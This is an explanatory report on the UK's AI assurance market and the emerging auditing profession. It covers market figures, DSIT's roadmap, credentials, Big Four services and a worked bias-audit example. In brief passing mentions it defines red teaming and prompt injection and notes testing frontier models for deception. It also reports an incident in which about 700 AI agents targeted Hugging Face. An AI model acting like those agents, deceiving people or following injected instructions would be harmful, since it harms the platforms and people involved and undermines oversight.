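# AI assurance and third-party auditing as a career: the UK's plan for a new profession

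## What AI assurance is and how big the UK market is

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system or the organisation behind it. People who do it test models for errors and bias, check whether a company follows its own procedures for managing AI, and write up the results for the customers, regulators or boards of directors who have to rely on them. Aviation and pharmaceuticals have had similar practices for decades. In the UK, the main promoter of the term is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It sees assurance both as a way to make AI more reliable and as an industry worth growing, and it now backs an effort to turn it into a profession. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) is the source of most of the commonly cited figures on the industry.

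AI assurance includes several practices. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the US, defines an audit as a process for scrutinising an AI system or the policies and processes around it. A technical audit measures a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias. A compliance audit checks whether a team has completed the steps that a rule or regulation requires, though the team may well have completed them for a model that performs badly. An impact assessment is done before deployment to predict how the system will benefit or harm people. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find out what harmful outputs they can get from it. Conformity assessment checks a product, process or organisation against a set standard, by testing, inspection or certification.

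These terms overlap, and many people use "audit" to mean assurance as a whole. When DRCF, the forum through which UK regulators coordinate their digital work, reviewed the market in July 2024, providers said there was no agreement on which services count as AI assurance. Their customers are unclear too. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports a survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers, half of whom thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" meant different things. Respondents tended to see an audit as formal and external, and testing as something a developer does before release. Nearly all knew of risk assessment (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% knew of bias audits, 61% of conformity assessment and 35% of red teaming. Asked what they would call the whole activity, 30% chose "AI governance" and 10% chose "AI assurance", the government's term,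 which one banker called "too woolly". Searching under the other names too would probably help anyone looking for this kind of work.

### Who counts as a third party

Groves and colleagues classify assurance by the assessor's contractual relationship with the organisation being assessed. They call it first-party when a company assesses its own products or practices, second-party when an outside provider has a contract with the organisation it assesses, and third-party when the reviewers have no contract with that organisation, for example because a government appointed them.

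DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), its plan for the industry, instead draws the line between companies that build or deploy AI and "third-party AI assurance providers", which assess customers' systems for a fee. Under this definition, an outside organisation is a third party regardless of who pays it.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can have it tested for bias in several ways. If its own engineers run the tests, the assurance is internal. If it hires a consultancy to run them, DSIT calls the work third-party, while Groves and colleagues call it second-party. A university group that tests the software without any contract is a third party on both definitions. The classification is harder if an employer considering the software pays a consultancy for the tests, because the consultancy has no contract with the vendor but does have a client with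 a stake in the result. Groves and colleagues concede that the boundary between second- and third-party work may not be clear cut in practice.

The disagreement matters because in much of the work DSIT wants to expand, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. DSIT's own case for outside assurance rests partly on focus groups, whose members said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer. One member said, "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff." A hired consultancy meets that demand in part, since it is separate from the developer but paid by it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, avoids the disagreement by counting both fee-charging firms and independent researchers as assurance providers.

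### The 2024 market count

DSIT commissioned three pieces of research for its 2024 report. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, estimated the size of the market. DG Cities ran the survey of 1,347 business leaders across seven industries and interviewed 30 senior leaders in self-driving vehicles, financial services and recruitment. Thinks, a research agency, held focus groups with 35 members of the public. Only Frontier's work produced market figures. According to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, Frontier's contract was worth £159,725 and ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024, so the count probably describes the market at the very start of 2024.

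Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is the value of an industry's output minus the inputs it buys. That made the UK market larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the US, Germany and France. *Where are we now with AI assurance*, an article from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, incorrectly reports GVA as revenue, but across the UK's AI sector, revenue in 2024 was about twice GVA.

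The 524 firms are a mixed group:

| Type of firm | Number | Share of the 524 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, with assurance as one line among several | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Companies that build AI are the largest group of suppliers. DSIT suggests this is because developers can see how a model was developed, which outsiders often cannot. Developers and specialised companies together account for 96% of the assurance workforce, or roughly 12,000 people. The other 215 firms have about 500 assurance staff between them, an average of a little over two each.

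DSIT does not split the 96% between developers and specialists, so we don't know how many people work for companies whose main business is checking AI. The specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the GVA, and the average across the market is about £80,000 per worker. If specialists are near that average, they employ roughly 4,500 people, though the real number could easily be a good deal lower or higher. For someone considering a job at a specialist company, "a few thousand jobs, mostly in small companies" is a better picture than the headline figure of 12,572. These jobs are likely to be in London, where between 47% and 69% of all suppliers are.

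DSIT's count also excludes charities, universities and research organisations because they do not sell commercial services. These groups are the most likely to do third-party work in the strict sense used by Groves and colleagues. The headline figure therefore includes many companies that may be checking their own systems and omits many assessors with no financial tie to the companies they study.

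In the 2025 roadmap, the minister's foreword repeats the figure of 524 companies, but the introduction refers to "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" and attributes this to the 2024 research. DSIT does not explain the difference, and no combination of the four categories adds up to 161. "UK-based" may mean that the lower figure excludes foreign-owned suppliers, though this is a guess. For companies that specialise in AI assurance, 84 is the safer figure to use.

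The number of specialised companies has surely grown, but likely by less than the fivefold increase in about two years that the official counts suggest. DSIT compares the 84 with the 17 that a government study of the AI sector found in 2023, and interprets the rise as significant growth. But a study that sets out to find assurance companies will find more of them than a study of the whole AI sector.

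The 2024 figures are still the ones in use. techUK, the technology trade association, relies on them in its June 2026 statement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The closest thing to a later count is Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, which DSIT commissioned in November 2024 and which covers a neighbouring market. It found 66 firms offering cyber security for AI, 14 of them specialists. Such counts depend heavily on how researchers define the market.

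### Who buys assurance, and why

Suppliers mainly sell technical tools for assessing AI systems and advice on how to check and manage them, in the form of consulting, training and procedures. An earlier DRCF study, which DSIT cites, found that larger providers tended to offer audits across a system's whole life with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones offered more hands-off audits of governance.

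Demand is strongest in industries that were already used to managing risk. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Makers of self-driving vehicles took to assurance easily because they already did safety testing, and some banks could fit AI into their existing risk management.

According to Frontier's analysis, most users seek assurance to limit risks to their reputation. DSIT treats this as a sign that buyers do not yet appreciate what assurance can do for them. It also suggests which risks they are paying to have checked. A company worried about its reputation has good reason to check for failures that customers and journalists would notice, but less reason to look for harms that fall on strangers or that nobody would trace back to it. Public pressure does not correct for this, since the focus groups also had a limited range of risks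 in mind, mainly physical and psychological harm and job losses. DSIT concludes that consumers' buying decisions give companies no clear signal about which risks matter most. Participants mostly did not want the details of an assessment and looked instead for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark.

The law is another reason to buy assurance, though much of it is foreign. UK buyers increasingly look to the EU AI Act and to New York City's rule requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. In the DG Cities survey, 86% of leaders expected their organisation to go on using AI tools, but only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with UK regulations. The most common reason for this discomfort was a poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%).

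Defence and security bodies have more practical reasons for using outside assessors than companies worried about their reputation. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a study by the Alan Turing Institute with Imperial College London, found that they do so because they lack skilled staff and resources in-house, want independent testing, and because of price. A defence body that buys an AI system has to deal with the system's faults, so it wants to know what they are.

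Demand for AI assurance is lower than the government would like. DSIT estimates that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market's current turnover, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* attributes the shortfall to four market failures. Two of them, uncertainty about where the AI market is going and a failure of coordination, are common in young industries and may fade. The other two are more persistent. One is information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows things the other does not, and buyers who cannot tell good assurance from bad will not pay extra for the good. The other is positive externalities, because many of the people who benefit when a company has its AI checked do not pay for it, so companies buy less checking than society would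 want. If that is right, market growth alone will not direct effort to the risks that matter most to the public.

### Two forecasts for 2035

DSIT has published two forecasts of the market's GVA in 2035, and the later one is almost three times the earlier. The 2024 report gives £6.53 billion. This is Frontier's baseline estimate, which assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers persist. However, it is described in the report's foreword and summary as a gain that depends on action.

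The 2025 roadmap gives a figure of "over £18.8 billion" if the country overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. A ministerial statement from the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), says "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum. The roadmap does not show how DSIT reached it. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, and the reasoning seems to be that the more AI companies use, the more there is to check.

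Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, with eleven years to go, the growth rates these forecasts imply are:

$$\left(\frac{6.53}{1.01}\right)^{1/11} - 1 \approx 18\% \qquad \left(\frac{18.8}{1.01}\right)^{1/11} - 1 \approx 30\%$$

At 18% a year the market doubles about every four years, and at 30% about every two and a half.

The higher forecast, £18.8 billion, requires growth of 30% a year for eleven years. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the GVA of the entire UK AI sector at £11.8 billion, so this forecast would make assurance alone larger than the whole sector was in 2024. But the sector's GVA had doubled in a single year, from £5.8 billion. If assurance kept its present size relative to the sector, about 9%, a market of £18.8 billion would require an AI sector of around £220 billion. Growth of 30% a year would be unremarkable for a few years in a young,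 booming industry, but it would be hard to sustain for eleven, so the lower forecast seems more sensible for planning. Outside government, a 2024 paper from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, used a different definition of the market and claimed that the UK could earn over £18 billion a year from it as early as 2030.

Both DSIT forecasts are in pounds, which makes them a poor guide to the number of jobs. At the present ratio of GVA to workers, £6.53 billion would mean some 81,000 people and £18.8 billion about 234,000, nearly three times the workforce of the whole AI sector in 2024. That ratio is unlikely to hold, because part of what the industry sells is software. Groves and colleagues describe AI-powered dashboards that gather a company's data and write its compliance report automatically. If growth comes from selling these tools, the market could become much larger without firms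 hiring many more auditors.

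## How the UK is building a profession, and how people enter it

Nobody needs a qualification to sell AI assurance in the UK, and buyers have few ways to tell a good provider from a bad one. To address this, DSIT plans to build a profession with an agreed set of skills, a code of ethics and eventually a certificate or a register, as set out in its September 2025 roadmap. Most of this does not exist yet, and for now people learn the work mainly from their employers.

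### Why the government started with people

DSIT sees four barriers to a market that customers can trust: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Certificates in AI assurance already exist, but DSIT found their quality hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. Assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to hire and keep people who know enough about machine learning, law and standards. Their clients are often reluctant to give assessors access to their systems, or do not know what assessors need to see. There is also little money for developing new ways to test AI, and developers and assessors have few places to work on them together.

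DSIT considered three ways to raise quality:

- **Credentials for people.** These can take the form of certification, which involves training and usually an exam, or registration, in which a professional body assesses the skills and experience someone already has.
- **Certification of processes.** A firm that sells bias audits, for example, would earn a quality mark for its method of auditing bias.
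- **Accreditation of firms.** UKAS would confirm that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify.

The government chose to start with people, largely because it thought the market was too young for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying processes would make services more consistent and could help UK firms sell abroad, but it is slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a quality mark for one method could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It is also hard to write one set of accreditation requirements for firms that do such different things, and there are few standards to accredit them against. UKAS was already piloting accreditation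 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, but that covers only a small part of the market.

The objection that methods are unsettled also applies to certifying people, because an examiner has to know what a competent bias audit looks like before marking a candidate's answer. DSIT partly accepts this. It says that setting up a regulated professional body immediately may be premature, and it wants the skills framework and the code of ethics first. Starting with people still makes some sense, because trained auditors can change their methods as the field develops, without waiting for someone to certify a new version of a process.

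DSIT's example of how to do this is the UK Cyber Security Council, which faced a similar lack of common standards in cyber security. The Council sets a general standard of competence and commitment for the whole workforce, with specialisms for further development. An employer can check both that someone is a sound professional and that they know a particular kind of work. DSIT does not say whether the scheme has improved cyber security work.

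AI auditing will probably be the first specialism. DSIT considers it more mature than the rest of the market and thinks it matters most for independent verification.

### The Consortium and its first year

In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial period of one year to lay the groundwork for the profession. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. According to BCS, the other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. None of the founding members is a specialist AI assurance company. Industry contributes through an advisory group led by techUK.

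BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
| Information access | Requirements for what assessors need to see |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how to fit with other countries' frameworks |
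| Building the profession | A vision paper, with recommendations on growth and future professionalisation |

This goes a little further than the roadmap, which left both certification and registration until after the groundwork. The Consortium has to design a registration process straight away, and the last workstream will consider whether to use certification or registration in the longer term. BCS describes a register as a likely way for people to show that they follow the code. If following the code is the only requirement for joining, clients will know that a registered person has accepted rules on conduct and independence, but not whether that person can test a model. The register would be much more useful if entry also depended on the skills framework.

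By early December 2026 the Consortium does not seem to have published a draft of either the code or the framework. The latest detailed account is techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting in London on 28 September. It describes work on both as "underway" and lists a session for practitioners to test the "emerging" skills framework against their own experience. It also says that the sector still has no agreed competency framework, clear career pathways or professional body to set standards. The Consortium has a one-year term, which gives it until about the summer of 2027 to finish.

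The Consortium also lost its sponsoring department within weeks of its launch, when a new Prime Minister abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but does not mention the Consortium. Penketh wrote in the BCS article *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was awaiting official confirmation of where the Consortium would sit. In September techUK still described it as supported by DSIT, so its new home is unclear. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the Consortium, remains responsible for AI and now attends cabinet. But a voluntary scheme needs a government department committed to it, particularly if the Consortium is to continue after its first year.

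### What happened to the Innovation Fund

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of assessing highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. There is no sign that this round opened. Most of the money seems to have gone to a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national institute for measurement science.

Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reported in January that the government was investing £10.5 million in the Centre, and called the Centre a "central pillar" of the Fund. NPL says the Centre will deliver on the Fund's objectives. The government's procurement notices on Find a Tender show that it awarded the contract directly to NPL, without competition, for an estimated four years from April 2026. If the £10.5 million came out of the £11 million Fund, only about £0.5 million is left for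 everyone else. That calculation may be too simple, though, because Find a Tender lists the contract at £12.6 million including VAT, more than the whole Fund.

In September techUK was still planning to discuss what the Fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so there may be a competitive round later, though a start-up hoping for a grant probably shouldn't count on it.

The Centre may do more for the profession than a round of small grants would have. It is contracted to research good practice and performance measures for AI, focusing on highly capable systems, and to help companies develop and validate assurance products. Auditors who measure the same model in different ways can reach different verdicts, a problem that a code of ethics won't fix. But the work has barely begun. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gives 10 November as the date of the opening event.

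### What skills auditors need

DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. They found that every audit role requires an understanding of risks and how to reduce them, of regulation and ethics, and of the sector in which the AI is used. Auditors also have to be able to judge both a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society.

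Beyond this common core, people who audit governance need more of what the researchers call soft skills, such as leadership and strategy, and people who carry out technical assessments need deeper knowledge of how complex AI systems work. A former compliance officer could plausibly move into governance auditing without learning to build models, while a data scientist would be better placed for technical assessment.

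*Going pro?*, by Groves and colleagues, reached similar conclusions from interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, including auditors, model evaluators and people who work on standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed on three areas of competence: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. They doubted that any one person would have deep expertise in all three, and preferred teams of specialists to generalists. One stressed the need for people who can "turn legal requirements into technical specifications". Another described working with data scientists from finance, whose experience of checking banks' models carried over well to other kinds of AI.

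This suggests specialising in one of the three areas and learning enough about the others to work with colleagues. But small firms cannot always afford a specialist in each area, so they might value someone who can cover two.

The skills also depend on the type of AI. Auditors of older predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, can use fairly well-established tests for bias. Generative models can give a different answer each time, so auditors have to design prompts and check whether small changes in wording alter the results. The most capable models also need specialists to test for risks such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. One practitioner said that the methods for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for generative models. A few years of auditing hiring software may therefore not adequately prepare someone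 to work on the risks of frontier AI.

### Ways in, and what the credentials test

The Turing researchers found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. Assurance providers train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. The best training is probably a job at a firm that already does audits, but this doesn't help people who can't get such a job without experience.

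The most realistic alternative is to enter from a neighbouring field. DSIT expects the new framework to support people moving from cyber security, data science, software development, internal audit and privacy. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought people with assurance experience in finance or cyber security were best suited to managing AI risks. A graduate might therefore do well to spend a few years in one of these fields and take on AI work there, instead of waiting for a job with "AI assurance" in the title.

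Several organisations sell credentials, which test quite different things. The best known is probably the AI Governance Professional certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Its multiple-choice exam covers the basics of how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how an organisation should govern its development and use. Groves and colleagues class it as a scheme designed for people who work inside a company, not for outside assessors.

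ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, offers a more specialised credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Its exam covers AI governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, so it suits experienced auditors who want to move into AI rather than newcomers.

Lead-auditor training for ISO/IEC 42001 usually takes about a week and ends with an exam on planning and leading an audit against the standard. It is the natural choice for someone who wants to work for a certification body. The course teaches how to check a company's system for managing AI, and a person can pass without having tested a model.

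Some smaller schemes are specifically for AI auditors. BABL AI, an auditing firm, and ForHumanity, a non-profit, train and certify auditors, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. BCS has a foundation certificate in the ethical building of AI.

None of the three larger credentials shows that someone can find a fault in a real system. A person aiming at technical work would probably get further with a published evaluation or a well-documented test of an open model, which an employer can read and judge directly. A certificate is more useful for governance work, because the job requires much of what the exams cover.

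### Pay and vacancies

There seem to be no reliable figures for pay or vacancies in UK AI assurance. DSIT reports that firms have trouble hiring, but not how many posts are empty or what they pay. The market's gross value added per worker is no guide to salaries, because it includes profits as well as wages.

One reason for the gap may be that the work has no standard job title. The Turing researchers found that existing occupational standards include the skills for AI audit but do not explicitly mention AI audit or assurance. Salary surveys by organisations that sell certificates need some caution, since high figures help to sell the certificates. Pay in neighbouring jobs, such as IT audit or model validation at a bank, is probably a better guide.

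Complaints about a skills shortage are also weak evidence that beginners will find work, because a firm that cannot find an experienced auditor may have nobody with time to train a new one.

### Would certification make auditors better?

DSIT argues for professional credentials mostly because they would build confidence. Firms could show that their staff are competent, customers would trust them more and buy more, and newcomers would know which courses were worth paying for. Practitioners seem to want credentials too. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a BCS survey in which four in five members wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. This suggests that certificates would sell, but it doesn't show whether employers would value them or whether audits would improve.

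Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also saw some benefit in certification or accreditation. They disagreed about who should certify, and many suggested their own organisation. Most accepted that government or a national accreditation scheme should back whoever does it, and one proposed that UKAS oversee the industry. The Consortium settles part of this dispute by putting BCS in charge and including UKAS. Conflicts of interest remain, because BCS had called for registration before it got the job, and BSI sells a service that audits algorithms. Some conflict was hard to avoid, since the organisations that know most about standards tend to sell them.

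More seriously, certification may not make assurance more effective. Clients who cannot judge an audit may also be unable to judge an auditor's certificate. One interviewee, who had a stake in certification, said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to know which are which. Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, which could even make a certificate a sign of inexperience. A general certificate could also give auditors false confidence in fields such as healthcare, where they might pass a system as safe without understanding its particular dangers.

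A poor standard limits even a very good auditor. Some interviewees complained that a company could comply with certain requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with either almost no effort or an enormous amount. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires auditors to measure bias in a prescribed way but doesn't require them to check whether the tool is accurate, so software that picks bad candidates from every group equally could score well.

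Certificates may also go out of date quickly. In the speech that O'Sullivan reported, Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, argued for a profession partly by citing recent incidents with AI agents. In one of them, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Auditing methods are least settled for AI agents, so a certificate based on today's established methods would be of little help in auditing them.

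Groves and colleagues still support professionalisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute is a member of the Consortium. They argue that missing evidence about which methods work is a reason to build a scheme that can change, rather than to wait, and they recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms. That seems right and is compatible with DSIT's plan. But DSIT's reasons mainly support a credential that customers recognise, and customers might recognise one long before anyone knows whether its holders do better audits.

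The value of the UK credential will probably depend on whether holders can lose it and whether candidates must have done real audits. Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified people who break professional norms, but the Consortium's code is voluntary, and the consequences of breaking it are not yet clear. Requiring audit experience would make the certificate much more informative, but it would also shut out newcomers, who already struggle to get that experience. One interviewee proposed a separate entry level, which would help only if employers were willing to hire at that level.

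## What audit firms, certifiers and the AI Security Institute check

An assessor's checks depend largely on what the client shares. DSIT lists five things an assessor may need: the system's requirements and limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, arrangements for monitoring and changing the system, and documents on how the company governs it. Some assessors get only documents, while others get "white box" access to the model's inner workings.

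Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, which sets out KPMG's approach, separates tests of the controls around an AI system from tests of what the system does. Accountancy firms and certifiers mainly test the controls, while technical testers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly test the system's behaviour.

### An accountancy firm's report on AI controls

A control is a step a company takes to prevent or catch a problem, such as requiring a manager to approve each new version of a model. In a controls report, an accountancy firm gives its opinion on whether a client's controls are well designed and whether staff carry them out. Firms often follow ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. In the US they use the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which govern the SOC 2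 reports that many software companies show their customers.

ISAE 3000 requires a subject matter and suitable criteria to judge it against. The subject matter could be a hiring algorithm's decisions or the company's process for assessing risk, as BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points out. So the standard allows an auditor to test a model directly. If an auditor reports only on controls, that is because the audit firm and its client agreed on that scope.

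Compact describes the work using an invented lender whose AI tool scores loan applicants. The auditor first agrees with the lender which system to examine and which criteria to use, in this case fairness, reliability and security. A risk analysis then determines which controls matter most, and the auditor writes a work programme listing the checks to make. To check fairness, the auditor finds out how the lender defines and measures it, and how it corrects bias in its data and models. The lender supplies policies, model documentation, test results and records of changes, and the auditor interviews staff and checks samples of the records. Finally, the auditor confirms the findings and issues a report with an opinion.

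The criteria vary by client, so two favourable reports may not mean the same thing. Compact recommends recognised frameworks to limit this problem, but a reader still has to check what the auditor agreed to examine.

The firm and client also agree on a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, though not impossible, and gives a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked effectively in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the controls had failed. If the lender is meant to review its model every week, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might pick ten of the year's 52 reviews and ask for evidence of each. An auditor giving limited assurance might ask the manager how the reviews work and look at one or two.

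Some reports cover only the design of the controls on a particular date, and others cover how they worked over several months. The second kind is much more useful, because a company can write a good procedure a week before the audit without ever having followed it.

### What the Big Four have launched

The four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have all announced AI assurance services since June 2025. Much of what they offer is advice, where the firm helps a client design its controls or assesses its readiness for a new rule. Independent assurance, by contrast, is a formal opinion for other people to rely on.

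PwC most clearly separates assurance from advice and testing. It launched "Assurance for AI" in the US in June 2025 (PwC, 2025) and in the UK that August (Consultancy.uk, 2025, *PwC to provide assurance for AI systems to clients*). The UK service gives independent assurance over "relevant AI controls", and PwC sells it separately from its advice and its testing of AI tools. KPMG's US firm followed in September. The firm offers risk assessments, hands-on testing and model validation, and lists formal attestation against frameworks such as SOC as a separate service (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*).

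The other two announcements focus more on advice. EY (2026) introduced services in April for AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls, which help clients "assess readiness". Deloitte (2026) expanded its US services in August, mostly to help clients set up governance, validate models and redesign controls, though it also mentions SOC reports and certifications.

In June 2025, EY's UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, warned that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reports his two reasons: an audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured did not work as expected, and models change as they take in new data, so they do not always react the same way to the same situation.

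Morgan's warning still seems to hold for complete assurance, though the firms now sell more than it might suggest. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises an "AI Risk Report", which gives formal assurance over how AI systems perform against recognised criteria. Limiting the opinion to stated criteria can also limit the firm's liability. None of the four firms advertises an opinion that a model will behave well whatever its users do with it. In April 2026, EY still described the difficulties of assuring AI as "dynamic and still emerging". Changes to a model are probably the easier of Morgan's two problems, because an auditor can check how a company approves updates and repeat the work after a big one. An auditor will find it much harder to say anything general about a chatbot that will receive millions of questions nobody has tested.

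The firms have also had trouble checking their own use of AI. KPMG removed a report on AI agents in June 2026 after GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, examined the report's 45 citations. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says only five pointed accurately to real sources. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* adds that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG said it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that it expects staff to verify sources.

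EY Canada withdrew a study of loyalty schemes in May after GPTZero judged 16 of its 27 references to be invented. The firm said it was reviewing why it had published the study (Consulting.ca, *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*, 2026). PwC Middle East corrected some citations in its reports and said it has quality controls that employees are expected to follow (ThePrint, *PwC latest Big Four firm caught in AI hallucination mess*, 2026). In its best-known case, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a $290,000 report with invented references, but maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings (Paoli, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, 2025).

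None of these documents was an assurance report, which normally goes through more review than a marketing study. Paoli also reports a more relevant warning from the UK's accountancy regulator, which said in June 2025 that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.

Typical jobs are in technology risk, IT audit and controls assurance. Junior staff collect evidence and test samples, while managers agree the scope and review the conclusions. An accounting or IT audit background suits this work best. PwC says its teams also include people with deep knowledge of machine learning, so data scientists can find work here too, particularly if they have validated models at a bank.

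### Certification and technical testing

A company seeking certification against ISO/IEC 42001 first chooses which parts of its business to include. In the first stage of the audit, the certifier's auditor mostly reads documents: the AI policy, the risk assessments, the assessments of how AI systems could affect people, and a statement of which of the standard's controls the company applies. In the second stage, the auditor interviews staff and checks records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The company has to deal with any serious failures before it gets a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

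UKAS accredits the certifiers that issue these certificates, under a scheme that was still a pilot in September 2025. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a buyer should check who issued a certificate as well as what it covers. Buyers can find accredited certifiers through UKAS's CertCheck service. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers must do when they audit AI management systems, but as Compact notes, it does not cover assurance of individual AI systems.

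A certificate may be weak evidence about the quality of any one piece of work, as KPMG's case shows. KPMG (2025) announced on 31 December 2025 that its international organisation had been certified against ISO/IEC 42001. Its faulty report on AI agents had been online since October and stayed there for about another six months. The certificate may not have covered the people who wrote the report, and no management system catches every error. But a customer who assumed from the certificate that KPMG checked its AI tools' output would have been wrong in this case.

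Technical testing examines the AI system more directly. In BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, testers check a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended. They use the technical standard ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently. DSIT treats certification against that standard as a future possibility, so for now a client mainly gets the test findings.

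Some newer certificates are based on technical tests. KPMG obtained one for an AI agent that interviews its staff, under the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 standard (KPMG, 2026). The agent went through more than 900 tests, including for invented facts and for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risk. The certificate still provides much more direct evidence about that agent than a management-system certificate could.

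Certifiers mainly employ lead auditors, who plan audits, interview staff and write up failures to meet the standard. People who already audit information security or quality management are well placed for these jobs. Technical testing requires data scientists or test engineers who can write code, handle clients' data safely and explain awkward results to them.

### What each check would find in a CV-screening tool

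Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose which job applicants to interview, and it selects 30% of one group and 50% of another. A bias auditor would divide the lower rate by the higher one to get the impact ratio:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

A ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible problem, according to a common rule of thumb from US employment regulators. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 40% of the first group. If each group had 20 applicants, the tool would have selected six from the first and ten from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation if each group had 1,000.

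Of the three checks, only the bias audit is sure to produce the 0.6 ratio. That ratio doesn't show what caused the gap, which might be biased training data, a requirement unrelated to the job, or a real difference in qualifications. It also doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates or how the next version will behave. The auditor may also miss a group if the employer has no data on it, which is often the case with disability.

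An auditor certifying the company against ISO/IEC 42001 would ask whether anyone had assessed the tool's effects on applicants, who is responsible for the tool, and what happens when a test gives a bad result. The answers could reveal that nobody tests for bias. But the auditor would not normally calculate the ratio, and might not look at this tool if the company had dozens of AI systems. A company that had measured 0.6, recorded its reasons for accepting it and set a date to review the decision might well keep its certificate.

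The findings in a controls report depend on how the control is worded. If the company has committed to calculating the ratio every month and investigating anything below 0.8, the auditor can pick several months and look for evidence that someone investigated the low results. If nobody did, the auditor reports an exception. But if the control is only to calculate the ratio every month, the company could get 0.6 every month for a year, file the results and still receive a favourable opinion.

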